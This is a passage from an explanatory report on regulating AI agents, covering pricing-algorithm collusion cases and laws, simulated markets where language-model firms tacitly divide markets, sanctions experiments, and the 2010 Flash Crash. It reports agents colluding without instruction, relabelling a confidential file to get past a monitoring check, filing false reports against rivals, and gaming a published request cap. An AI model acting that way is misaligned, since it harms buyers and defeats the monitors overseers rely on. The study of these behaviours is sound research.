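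The settlement is small when divided among the companies paying it and the renters it covers. The companies pay an average of less than $9 million each. The settlement covers millions of renters over about seven years, and if 5 million of them shared the money equally, each would get $72 before lawyers' fees. An illegal increase of $10 a month would have cost a tenant more than that within eight months. The companies also promised to change their practices, which may be worth more to future tenants than the money.

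State governments have pursued their own claims. Nine states reached a $7 million settlement with the landlord LivCor, which a judge approved in June (MLex, *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*, 2026). Courthouse News reported that Greystar, which manages over 820,000 rental units, agreed to pay nine states the same amount. The District of Columbia obtained $9.3 million from two other landlords in September (Monterose, *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*, 2026).

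RealPage has argued that its federal settlement leaves the states nothing to sue over, but the states disagree. Morrison Foerster reports that a federal court has allowed a group of states to continue their case against RealPage and three landlords.

### California and New York

Two states also changed their statutes in 2025. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, prohibits using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing anyone into adopting the price that such an algorithm recommends. The term covers any method, used by two or more people, that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. Plaintiffs under California law no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action, so they can more easily reach the stage of demanding documents.

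Two shops that give separate instructions to the same commercial language model might well be using a common pricing algorithm under this definition. But without coercion, a plaintiff would still need to show an agreement. Two shops that use different software fall outside the definition.

New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only residential rents but requires less proof, since the state does not have to show that landlords intended to coordinate. A landlord may not knowingly or recklessly set rents on the recommendation of software that collects information from two or more landlords and processes it to recommend terms. The law does not exempt public information, so it appears to forbid some uses of advertised rents that the RealPage judgment allows.

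A ban on a shared service cannot go much further than this. It does not cover a large landlord that builds its own agent and has it read rental websites. If several large landlords did this, and their agents learned that discounts start price wars, tenants would be no better off than before the ban. Smaller landlords, who cannot afford to build an agent, would face the strictest rule.

### Limits on data, tests of prices and audits

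Regulators could extend data limits from private information to public prices. A seller who cannot see a rival's price cannot punish a price cut, but also cannot beat the rival's price, and most price competition depends on that. Data limits also would not prevent the harm in Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' result, where Smith set prices at random, ignored his rival completely, and still raised what customers paid. The limits are well suited to shared tools, where officials can inspect what goes into one company's servers, but they are a poor general remedy.

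Another approach is to examine the outcome without determining how it came about. In Britain, tacit coordination falls outside the ban on anti-competitive agreements, but the Competition and Markets Authority can already investigate a whole market without evidence of wrongdoing and order companies to sell parts of their business. A second Mondaq article describes this power as a way to deal with algorithms that react predictably to one another.

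It is hard to decide which prices are too high. Rents also rise because a city has too few homes, and petrol margins differ between towns for many innocent reasons. The German researchers could compare thousands of stations before and after the software spread, but a regulator will often have only a handful of sellers who all adopted it years ago. Mallesh Pai, an economist quoted in Quanta, thinks it is very hard for a regulator to object to prices without some notion of a threat or an agreement. In a market investigation, officials do not have to prove guilt, but they still need a persuasive estimate of what prices would have been under competition.

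An auditor could examine the software itself by repeating Calvano's experiment. The auditor would place a company's pricing agent in a simulated market, cut a rival's price and record the response. Matching or slightly beating the cut would be ordinary competition. If Smith charged $15, Jones's agent would earn $400 by charging $14 but only $100 by charging $11. If it chose $11, the auditor could ask why it had given up $300. This test would catch crude retaliation, but a company could defend the drop as an attempt to win repeat customers.

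Hartline and his colleagues propose a test that does not depend on retaliation. They would allow only pricing algorithms without swap regret, which they can check for without reading the code. In the lamp example, Jones would pass and Smith would fail, because Smith sold nothing on the 70 days he charged $16 and would have earned $28,000 more by charging $14 on those days. The auditor must estimate how many lamps Smith would have sold at other prices, which is harder in a real market than in an invented one.

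Aaron Roth, who worked with Collina, doubts the whole approach. He says that one way to have regret is to be "kind of dumb", which has not historically been illegal. A florist who raises her prices at random on some mornings makes a mistake that normally costs only her, but Hartline's rule would make it an offence if she used software to do it. It would make more sense to apply the rule first to large sellers in markets with few competitors, where the harm is greatest and the sellers can afford an audit.

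Audits are less reliable when the pricing algorithm is a language model. In Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer's experiment, a small difference in the instructions changed the prices. A company could submit its agent for audit with one prompt and run it with another, or edit the prompt in good faith a month later. Auditors would have to test the model together with its instructions and repeat the test after each significant change.

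### What a better-behaved agent could do

A law-following agent would turn down an invitation to fix prices and would refuse to use a rival's confidential data in its calculations. That would prevent the poster sellers' price-fixing and, if the allegations are true, much of the conduct in the RealPage and casino cases. But the agent would have no reason to abandon a high price it had reached by watching a public website.

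An agent with fuller values might keep prices low. Among the clinics, one agent's restraint only moved the antibiotic shortage to different patients, but one restrained seller in a two-seller market can do much more. If Smith's agent cared about customers enough to charge $12 every day, Jones could sell nothing above that price, and every customer would save at least $4 a lamp. Smith's agent would not have to coordinate with Jones's agent or know anything about the wider market.

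Smith's profit, however, would fall from $300 a day to $100 at best, and to nothing if Jones charged $11, so he would soon buy a different agent. Sellers are therefore unlikely to keep using pricing agents with good values unless every seller has to. A legislature that could require this could more easily impose a narrower rule, such as a ban on giving up profit to punish a price cut. Putting such a rule in the agents' instructions might not be enough to make them obey it. Pierucci and colleagues studied this problem by comparing written prohibitions with enforced sanctions in a simulated market.

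## Written prohibitions and enforced sanctions in a simulated market

Pierucci and colleagues call their approach Institutional AI. They aim to align a group of agents by designing the rules, monitoring and penalties around them, much as a state does for companies. The deliberate rule-breaking and unplanned collusion described earlier are two of their reasons for not relying on training alone. Another is that training can leave a model with a different goal from the one its developers intended. In one experiment, an agent was trained on game levels where a coin always lay at the right-hand end. It learned to run to the right, and it ignored the coin when researchers moved it.

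Pierucci and colleagues tested the approach in *Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets* (January 2026), with Bracale Syrnikov as lead author. They had pairs of language models run competing firms under no rule, under a written ban on collusion, or under published sanctions that a program applied automatically.

### How two firms divide a market

The market came from an earlier experiment in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), in which LLM agents ran two firms that sold the same two products for 50 rounds. In each round, the firms chose how much of each product to make. Each product's price was 100 − Q/2, where Q was the firms' combined output of that product. Economists call this arrangement Cournot competition. In the main version, one firm could make product A for $40 and product B for $50, and the other firm had the opposite costs. The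 agents could not communicate, but each saw past prices and its own market shares, and could leave itself notes for later rounds.

If both firms compete, each makes about 47 units of the product that is cheaper for it to make and 27 of the other, and earns about $1,444 a round. If each makes only its cheaper product, it can sell 60 units at $70 and earn $1,800. A firm could then gain another $200 by selling 20 units of its rival's product, but this would cost the rival $600. If the rival retaliated and both went back to competing, each would earn about $356 less a round than when they divided the market.

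The models found this arrangement without anyone suggesting collusion. In a typical run with GPT-4.1, each firm became the only seller of one product, and buyers kept about 73% of the surplus they would have had under competition. Surplus is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they paid. One agent's notes included a warning to watch for "sudden retaliation" from its competitor. However, the models had been told that making very little or none of a product might be justified if this was more profitable, which is a fairly strong hint.

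### The ban and the sanctions

Pierucci and colleagues left this hint out of their instructions. They paired each of three models (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with a copy of itself and with each of the other two, which gave six pairings. Each pairing played 15 runs under each condition, for a total of 90 runs per condition.

The written ban was a notice in each agent's instructions. It prohibited coordinating output with competitors, dividing the market, and restricting production to raise prices. It also warned that someone might be monitoring the agent's decisions.

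In the sanctions condition, a program checked the public record of the market every round. It looked for firms that changed output in step, quantities that stayed unusually similar, products dominated by one seller, and firms that concentrated on one product. A firm that triggered these checks first received a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200, and finally a temporary suspension from the market. A firm could return to good standing by behaving well for long enough. Every round, each agent received a notice with both firms' status and advice on how to recover. The program never changed the quantities an agent chose.

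The researchers graded each run from 0 to 4 by how much more divided the market was than it would have been under competition. They measured how unevenly a firm split its output between the products and how far one seller dominated a product. For example, with the costs above, a competing firm puts about 64% of its output into its cheaper product. If either firm exceeded about 84%, the run counted as severe collusion (tier 4).

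### Results

The number of runs in each tier, out of 90 per condition, was as follows.

| Collusion tier | No rule | Written ban | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (mild) | 10 | 10 | 43 |
| 2 (moderate) | 16 | 18 | 25 |
| 3 (strong) | 19 | 22 | 17 |
| 4 (severe) | 45 | 40 | 5 |
| Mean tier | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |

Sanctions cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%. The written ban produced no reliable improvement, and its effect depended on the model. With the ban, the mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 among pairs of Grok-4 Fast agents but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 among pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents.

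Runs by the same pair of models resemble one another, so the 90 runs are weaker evidence than 90 independent markets would be. The researchers therefore also compared results by pairing, and all six pairings improved under sanctions. If sanctions had no effect, all six would move in the same direction only 1 time in 32. This is reasonably good evidence, and the strongest this test can give with six pairings.

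The published rules alone did not deter many agents. The program acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. In those 81 runs, the first sanction took effect in about the fifth round on average. Most of the improvement seems to have come from penalising collusion after it started.

It is less clear how much buyers gained. Total profits fell by 16%, but part of this was the fines, and the pooled results cover market structure and profits, not what buyers paid. The collusion scale can also miss price increases. If both firms cut their output of both products by a quarter, prices would rise, but the run would still look fully competitive on the scale because the division of the market would not change. The sanctions program penalised the same two features that the scale measured, so agents could have improved their grades without benefiting buyers as much.

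### How large a sanction has to be

A simpler market with one product shows what a sanction has to achieve. Two firms can each make the product for $40, and the price is again 100 − Q/2. If the firms make q₁ and q₂ units, the first firm earns

(100 − (q₁ + q₂)/2 − 40) × q₁.

Each firm earns the most by making 60 units minus half its rival's output. So when each makes 40 units, neither can earn more by changing its own output. The price is then $60, and each firm earns $20 × 40 = $800 a round.

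If the firms collude to maximise their joint profit, they make 30 units each. The price rises to $70, and each firm earns 30 × $30 = $900. Each therefore earns an extra $100 a round by colluding.

Pierucci and colleagues write this extra profit as Δπ, the chance of triggering a sanction as p, and the expected cost of the sanction to the firm as S. A colluding firm expects to earn 900 − pS, and a competing firm earns 800. Competing is at least as profitable when 800 ≥ 900 − pS, which rearranges to

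pS ≥ Δπ.

With a 20% chance of detection each round, the sanction must be at least $500 to leave a firm that cares only about profit with no reason to collude. The approach is attractive because the regulator does not need to know anything about the agent's values.

The required sanction depends heavily on the period that the chance of detection covers. If the chance is 20% over five rounds, the firm gains $500 in that time, and the sanction must be $2,500. If the chance is only 1% a round, the sanction must be $10,000. That is more than 11 rounds of collusive profit, and a firm may not be able to pay it.

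Dividing the two-product market was worth about $356 a round. A first-level fine of 35% would take $630 from a firm earning $1,800, so it would deter a rational firm only if the chance of paying it were at least 57%. For a 100% fine, a 20% chance would be enough.

Small fines have worked less well. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes a price-setting game in which a language model acted as a warden and fined the sellers, usually a few percent of their overall profit. Collusion generally changed little, and it did not fall at all when the sellers were given some instructions. This is roughly what the condition predicts, since collusion raises profit by 12.5% in the one-product example, and a 3% fine would not deter it even if detection were certain.

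A fine that rises with the harm can be effective even if it takes only a small share of profit on average. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* tested a penalty that grew as sellers kept prices above the competitive level. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the penalty lowered prices from 0.57 to 0.08. The paper reports that by the end the penalty was taking less than 5% of profit, because prices were already close to competitive. The design follows work by the economist Joseph Harrington. In his model, damages that grow with the overcharge lower the price a cartel eventually settles on, while a fixed fine does not change it.

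### What the written ban could not test

The ban was only an instruction in the prompt, and nobody had trained the models to prioritize it. Its failure is weak evidence against law-following AI as O'Keefe and colleagues propose it, because developers would probably use training as well as instructions. The 2026 intrusions are a reason to be cautious about trained obedience too, though they involved a very different task.

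The ban also gave the agents somewhat conflicting instructions. It prohibited specialising in one product while leaving the other to a competitor, but told each agent to choose the quantities that maximised its own firm's profit. Competing firms normally specialise to some extent, so an agent could not easily tell when ordinary specialisation became market division.

Agents in the sanctions condition received better instructions as well as fines. Their notices told them whether they were under review and advised them to diversify across products. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of the fines from the effect of the instructions. A version with notices but no fines would have helped to do so. The researchers also used pilot runs to choose the fine levels before collecting their results, but they describe no similar tuning of the ban.

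The pricing study better separates the effect of a financial penalty from the effect of written instructions. The sellers received no information about the penalty except their reduced profits, and prices still fell almost to the competitive level. A written warning that someone was monitoring the market also lowered prices, but only to 0.24 on the same scale. These figures are fairly rough because the study used one model, DeepSeek-V3.1, and seven runs per condition for each version of the prompt.

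By contrast, written rules worked well in an experiment reported in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026). An agent had a confidential file and needed a specialist to work on it. A specialist in another organisation offered the best result, but the agent was not allowed to send the file there unless it got approval or the sensitive material was removed with authorisation. With no written rule, the agent broke this restriction in 46 of 384 runs. A brief written rule reduced the violations to 27, and a detailed one reduced them to zero.

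The detailed rule was probably much easier to follow than the ban on collusion. It prohibited one recognisable action and made clear that the restriction still applied if the file was summarised, translated or relabelled. It also directed the agent to use a specialist in its own organisation or ask for approval. Approval gave the agent a payoff of 9 instead of 10, a loss of a tenth, whereas a firm in the divided market would have had to give up about a fifth of its profit. Written rules may therefore work better for acts that an agent can recognise in its own conduct than for harm that also depends on what others do.

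### What the monitor could see

Detection was easy in the simulated market because the program had access to every quantity, price and market share, and the firms could not falsify them. A real competition authority often has to estimate output from incomplete records, and firms have reasons to hide it. The program could also sanction a firm without proof of an agreement, which US antitrust law would generally require.

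In the confidential-file experiment, Abdullah X tested what happens when a monitor relies on a record that an agent can change. A program checked the file's current label before allowing the agent to send it out. In 96 runs, the agent could get the file past this check by relabelling it, even though the original restriction still applied. Agents used this loophole in 22 of those runs, although nobody had told them to look for one. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of the 22.

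A program that checked the file's original permissions instead allowed no violations. It blocked prohibited attempts in 51 of 384 runs, and in 44 of those the agent then finished the task by a permitted route. There were also no violations under the written rule, but only the program would have protected the file if the agent had ignored its instructions.

A regulator may have a harder job than the program did, because it may arrive after firms have been colluding for years. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) points out that earlier experiments, including the one with sanctions, intervened while collusion was still forming. In the sanctions experiment, an average of five rounds passed before the first sanction, which gave the agents little time to settle into a stable arrangement.

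### More than two firms

Collusion is close to its easiest when there are only two firms. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports that patient language-model sellers raised prices by 36% in a market of three, 11% in a market of four and only 3% in a market of five. If real markets behave similarly, those with many sellers may need sanctions less than a two-firm simulation suggests.

The pricing study also tested a market with a third seller, which set random prices around the competitive level and did not try to undercut anyone. The two language models lowered their prices below the competitive benchmark for the enlarged market. None of the penalties or warnings had this effect on the agents with the highest starting prices. Regulators usually cannot add a competitor this easily, but they can block a merger that would remove one.

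Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to test sanctions with three or more firms and with firms that can talk to each other. With more firms, the program would have more conduct to monitor, and it might be harder to distinguish a coordinated change in output from separate responses to the same news.

### False reports

A regulator that cannot see everything may depend on reports from participants, which dishonest agents can exploit. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, put equal numbers of well-behaved and badly behaved agents in three simulated environments. The agents marketed products on social media, competed as chatbots or fished from a shared lake. Each environment had written rules, and agents could report each other for breaking them. In the simplest version, any report removed the accused agent immediately.

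The researchers made some of the bad agents by training a model on bad advice and insecure computer code, both unrelated to these environments. These agents broke the rules more often than the good ones. On social media and among the chatbots, they also filed false reports against competitors, and the system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones. At the lake, their reports were mostly accurate, probably because every agent loses when another takes too many fish. Agents that were only instructed to win aggressively were less selective about whom they reported there, and their reports removed most of their competitors within three rounds.

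False reports weaken deterrence as well as harming innocent firms. Suppose a competing firm in the one-product market has a chance f of being sanctioned by mistake. It expects to earn 800 − fS, and the condition for deterrence becomes (p − f)S ≥ Δπ. If p is 20% and f is 5%, the sanction must rise from $500 to $667. If false reports raise f to 20%, no sanction is large enough, because a firm is just as likely to pay it whether or not it colludes.

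Ye and Steinhardt tried several remedies. Having a small language model check each report helped in every setting, but an agent that lied could file another report in the next round. Removing agents whose reports failed the check stopped this, but it also removed honest agents that had made a mistake. In one setting, removal separated good agents from bad ones worse than chance.

The most consistent remedy was to give each agent a reputation and make every further false report more costly. An agent starts with a score of 2/3. After v reports that pass the check and f that fail, where f is now a count of false reports, its score is

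(2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f)).

A higher k makes each false report lower an agent's score more. With k = 3, an agent that has filed ten true and ten false reports has a score of 0.07. If each false report counted the same as a true one, the score would be 0.52, and the agent could keep mixing truth with lies. Reports from agents with low scores carry little weight, so they seldom trigger a check. This system came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of environment and bad agent.

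The remedy still depends on the checker, and Ye and Steinhardt did not test agents that try to deceive it. A company could also replace agents that have ruined reputations with new ones, unless the law required it to register the new agents and attached their reputations to the company.

### Agents told to help everyone

Agents with better goals might make much of this machinery unnecessary. Abdullah X tests this on a small scale in a second experiment, where four agents shared 100 units of computing capacity. Every agent could see how much capacity each of the four tasks needed and how valuable it was, and then submitted one request. If the total requested exceeded the capacity, the system reduced all requests in proportion.

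The researcher told the agents to maximise either their own payoff or everyone's. With GPT-4.1 Mini and no limit on requests, average efficiency was 0.997 when the agents pursued their own payoff and 0.825 when they pursued everyone's. Some of the agents trying to help everyone requested capacity for the whole group's needs, and when several did this at once, the system gave too much to the wrong tasks. A limit of 30 units per request, which the agents could not see, raised efficiency to 0.958 for the agents pursuing everyone's payoff.

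Across all the models, publishing the limit led some agents that needed less than 30 units to request exactly 30. This happened in 16 of 256 decisions by agents pursuing the common good, compared with 2 when the limit was hidden. A short instruction to request only what the task needed reduced the number to zero.

The researcher noticed the GPT-4.1 Mini result only after the main analysis and treats it as a hypothesis. An instruction to maximise total welfare is also far from complete human values. But these agents had the information about one another that the clinics' purchasing agents lacked. They still divided the capacity worse than selfish agents did, because nobody had decided which agent should request what.

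## The 2010 Flash Crash and rules for a whole market

A cap on requests helped some of the agents in Abdullah X's experiment even though they could not see it. US stock exchanges have enforced a similar limit on real trading programs for more than a decade. An exchange will not complete a trade at a price too far from the share's recent average, no matter who placed the order or why. Regulators introduced this limit in response to the crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The programs involved were much simpler than today's AI agents, but there were many of them, and most were doing their narrow jobs as designed.

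### Twenty minutes of selling

Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the afternoon in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Prices were already falling because of the European debt crisis. The trouble started in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. By 2:30 p.m., the buy orders waiting in that market had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

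At 2:32, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it held. The staff did not name the company, but MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) notes that many people blamed Waddell & Reed, which denied disrupting the market intentionally. The seller used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same number of contracts had taken the company more than five hours, when it used a mix of manual trading and programs that factored in price and time as well as volume.

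High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly and hold little for long, bought many of the first contracts and soon tried to sell them. There were few other buyers, so they traded the contracts among themselves. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The fund's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. If volume rises from 20,000 to 50,000 contracts a minute, for example, a 9% rule raises sales from 1,800 to 4,500 a minute, even if no new buyers have appeared.

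The E-Mini fell about 3% in four minutes and another 1.7% in 15 seconds. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover, although the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

Individual shares then fared much worse. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell them used programs that paused after a large price move, and these programs paused at about the same time. Staff did not know whether the data were wrong or some catastrophe had happened, so a significant number of firms withdrew completely. This left "stub quotes", absurd prices that firms post only to meet a duty to keep quoting. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the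 market closed. Most prices were back to normal by 3:00.

Withdrawing was prudent for each firm, and the CFTC and SEC staff noted that one firm's withdrawal might have had little effect on the market. A firm that cared more about other investors might have stayed, but it would have risked heavy losses without knowing whether other firms would stay. The mutual fund could have done better by giving its program a minimum price, which required no additional values.

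### Disputed causes

The fund's sale was probably a necessary part of the crash, though an earlier, slower sale by the fund had not caused one. Several market participants told Euromoney's *Securities trading* that the sale did not cause the crash. It was only about 1.5% of the 5.1 million contracts traded that day, by the figures in *The Flash Crash*, a study by Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle and colleagues. But much of that volume was traders passing contracts back and forth. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors making longer-lasting changes to their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts and bought about 50,000. The fund's program sold 35,000 of those 80,000, more than the 30,000 by which these investors' sales exceeded their purchases.

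Kirilenko and colleagues also found that the 16 high-frequency traders in the E-Mini behaved much as they had on the previous three days. They concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. An inspector who had examined the traders' programs on 5 May would have had no reason to expect them to worsen a crash.

One person did break the law that day. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, used a program to place large sell orders that he intended to cancel, a practice called spoofing. The orders made it look as if many people wanted to sell. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), they made up 20–29% of the sell orders waiting in the E-Mini market, and the program modified them more than 81,000 times that day so that very few would trade. It cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. New York time, about a minute before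 the steepest fall began.

Sarao admitted contributing to the imbalance between buyers and sellers. FindKnowDo's *CFTC Proposes Consent Order to Resolve Price Manipulation and Spoofing Case* argues that he did not cause the crash, because he did the same thing on many other days. This is a good reason not to treat him as the main cause, but the same conduct can do more damage on a day when buyers are scarce.

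A court ordered Sarao to pay more than $38 million in 2016. In January 2020, a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020). The criminal case ended almost ten years after the crash and dealt with only one of the people who may have contributed to it.

### Four rules and how long they took

Regulators had four main rules in operation within about ten years of the crash.

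| Rule | Start | Time since the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Trading pauses for single stocks | June 2010 | 5 weeks |
| Market Access Rule | January 2011 | 8 months |
| Price bands | April 2013 | 2 years, 11 months |
| Consolidated audit trail | 2020, when brokers began reporting | 10 years |

The first rule stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. The exchanges wrote the rule themselves as a trial, starting with the S&P 500 companies and adding several hundred others in September. The SEC could act this quickly because it already supervised the exchanges, whereas legislation on AI in general has taken much longer. Under the rule, though, a trade at a bad price could still take place before the pause began.

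The price bands replaced these pauses and prevent the bad trade itself. The exchanges set out the details of this system, called limit up-limit down, in the LULD Plan, which they filed in April 2011. The SEC approved the plan as a trial in May 2012 and permanently in April 2019.

Under the Market Access Rule, brokers that send orders to exchanges must have controls that stop orders that exceed set financial limits or appear to be mistakes. The SEC proposed the rule in January 2010, before the crash. It places a duty on deployers, and only the pauses and bands limit the market as a whole.

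The audit trail is a database of orders and trades across US share markets. It lets investigators see who did what, but it does not stop anything. The Fiscal Times reports that the SEC was shocked at how hard it was to understand what had happened on 6 May. The database has since cost much more to run than the SEC estimated. InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* (2025) describes cuts that the SEC approved after an appeals court struck down the database's funding model. The SEC (2026) opened a full review in April 2026, and according to Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life*, one question is whether to replace the database with a different one.

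### A $25 share

For most large companies' shares, the bands are 5% above and below a reference price, which is the average price over the previous five minutes. If the reference price is $25, trades can take place only between $23.75 and $26.25.

Suppose a wave of selling uses up all the buy orders down to $23.80, leaving only a stub quote of one cent. On 6 May 2010, the next seller willing to accept any price would have received one cent. With the bands, the exchange marks the one-cent quote as unexecutable, and the seller's order can wait at $23.75. When the lowest offer reaches that price, a 15-second countdown called a limit state begins. If buyers take all the shares offered at $23.75, or the sellers cancel their orders, trading continues. Otherwise, trading in the stock stops everywhere for at least five minutes.

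The bands move with the market. If the average price over the next five minutes is $24.20, the new bands are $22.99 and $25.41. The reference price changes only when the new average differs from it by at least 1%, so smaller movements don't change the bands.

This design limits how fast a price can fall but not how far. A share that lost 1% every minute would stay within its bands, because it would usually be about 2.5% below its five-minute average, or a little more when the reference price lagged. After half an hour it would have lost 26%. This is partly intentional, since a company's shares should fall if it announces terrible news. If the whole market falls 7% in a day, a separate circuit breaker stops all trading for 15 minutes.

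When the SEC made the bands permanent in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market* (2019), it noted that over 90% of limit states ended within five seconds. Its economists had found less extreme short-lived volatility than under the earlier pauses, though the result depended on the method. Another analysis found more pauses and cancelled trades in smaller companies' shares. The SEC suspected that inaccurate reference prices at the start of the day were the cause, and had since changed how the exchanges set them. The evidence is moderately good, but much of it comes from the organisations that designed or approved the rule.

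### Knight Capital

The Market Access Rule was already in force on 1 August 2012, when a faulty software update at the broker Knight Capital activated an old, defective function. The system no longer registered when an order had been filled, so it kept buying and selling. The SEC (2013) found that the system sent over 4 million orders in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million.

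The bands were not yet in effect, but they probably would not have prevented most of Knight's loss, because a firm can ruin itself at fairly ordinary prices if it makes enough bad trades. Knight traded over 397 million shares and lost an average of about $1.16 on each. For a $25 share, that is less than the $1.25 between the reference price and either band.

A control that compared outgoing orders with customers' orders would have caught the fault very quickly, because the totals were 4 million and 212. The SEC charged Knight with lacking adequate controls of this kind. Before the market opened, Knight's system had also sent staff 97 automated emails identifying an error, and nobody acted on them. In October 2013, Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the first the SEC had brought under the rule.

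In the Knight case, duties on deployers and system-level rules differ in how they can fail. The Market Access Rule depended on Knight to install and test its own controls, whereas an exchange applies price bands even to a broker that has done neither. Giving the software more human values would not have helped, because it was wrong about a basic fact.

### Too many pauses in 2015

Heavy selling caused by fears about China's economy severely tested the bands on the morning of 24 August 2015. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading halts. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds whose shares trade on an exchange.

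A fund's shares normally stay close to the value of the investments it owns, because traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. Doing this is difficult when some of the investments are not trading. The SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) found that by 9:35, five minutes after the market opened, the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38% of the S&P 500 stocks listed there. Traders could not tell exactly what many funds were worth, so they offered to buy far fewer fund shares than usual.

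Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that both a surge in trading and a shortage of waiting orders made funds more likely to pause. Funds whose prices usually moved most closely with the S&P 500 were 21 times as likely to pause as those whose prices moved least closely with it. Investors who want to reduce their exposure to the whole market quickly would naturally sell these funds, so many may have done so at once.

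Some of the halts caused later ones. One exchange, NYSE Arca, limited how far a price could move in the auction that restarted trading. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* quotes the SEC as finding that these auctions left many orders unfilled. Trading then resumed at a price that was still wrong, and the next large price movement could halt it again. The affected products averaged more than three halts each.

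The market-wide circuit breaker did not activate, partly because it relied on outdated prices. The S&P 500 index used each share's latest price on its main exchange, so a share that had not yet traded there counted at Friday's closing price. If 40% of the index by value has not opened and the rest has fallen 8%, the index falls only 4.8%. At its lowest on 24 August, the index was down 5.2%, while the largest fund tracking it had fallen 7.8%. An accurate index might therefore have triggered the breaker, though it is unclear whether halting the whole market would have been better.

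The exchanges changed the restart auctions in November 2017, more than two years later. They now widen the permitted price range gradually, and no exchange may resume trading in a share until the share's main exchange has held an auction. In 2019, the SEC also approved narrower bands for the first 15 minutes of the day because the wider bands had let too many mistaken trades through. It approved them even though past data suggested that the change could quadruple the number of limit states in shares.

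Limits that are too tight can make a panic worse. In January 2016, China introduced market-wide circuit breakers, which halted trading on their first day. Investors who expected another halt then had a reason to sell before it came. The authorities suspended the system within a week.

### AI trading agents

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the financial system as a whole, considered more advanced trading systems in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (April 2025). It warned that firms relying on similar AI models could take similar positions and then sell together under stress. It also raised the possibility of a model learning that crises are profitable and acting to make them more likely.

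Price bands should help with the first risk, because they respond to a sudden fall whatever the reason for selling. The second risk is harder to address, because an agent that learned how the bands work could push a price down just slowly enough to avoid a pause, or trigger pauses if it found a way to profit from them. Laws against manipulation would often cover this, but Sarao's case took years even though he had plainly intended to mislead people. An agent might learn the same strategy from profits alone, and investigators would need detailed trading records to notice it, which is a fairly strong reason for the SEC to keep something like the audit trail.

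### What a rule for a whole system needs

Three features of share trading made the bands possible. Trades go through licensed venues or firms, which have to apply the bands. The rule depends on price, which exchanges can measure almost immediately. Exchanges can also stop trading. The events of August 2015 showed that price measurements have to be accurate as well as fast.

It also helps that a short stop in share trading does little damage and that exchanges can cancel bad trades afterwards. Stopping can do more damage in other settings, as when Waymo's cars stopped during San Francisco's power failure and blocked the streets. Some errors, such as those that cause a collision, also can't be reversed.

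Robotaxis otherwise meet the conditions fairly well. California issues permits to the companies, can count the cars in an area, and lets local officials order them to leave. The invented clinics could too, since wholesalers need licences in most countries, know how much stock they have and can refuse an order.

Trading halts and price bands are a poor fit for rental housing. Landlords do not have to let their flats through a single exchange, and a halt would mainly hurt people who need somewhere to live. A band around recent rents would also miss most collusion, because colluding landlords keep rents steadily high and the recent average would already include the overcharge.

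Agents on the open internet usually have no venue. A company can limit and stop the agents it runs, as OpenAI could have done before the Hugging Face intrusion, but nobody sees the combined activity of agents from many companies. Tomašev and colleagues propose separate markets for agents, which would create a venue. However, a principal could send an agent elsewhere unless the law or some practical advantage kept it in those markets.

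Payments may be the most promising place to start, because banks and card networks already need licences, record each transaction and can block payments. A regulator could require them to identify payments made by AI agents and to slow those payments down when agents' total spending on a scarce medicine suddenly rose. This rule would have given the clinics' region some warning, but it would not detect agents that did harm without buying anything.

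## Liability when many systems contribute to a harm

A court can award compensation even if the agents did not trade on a licensed venue and nobody was tracking their combined activity. Liability can therefore apply to systems that no regulator has yet considered. But liability prevents harm only if whoever could prevent the harm expects to pay for it.

### Paying for harm as a reason to prevent it

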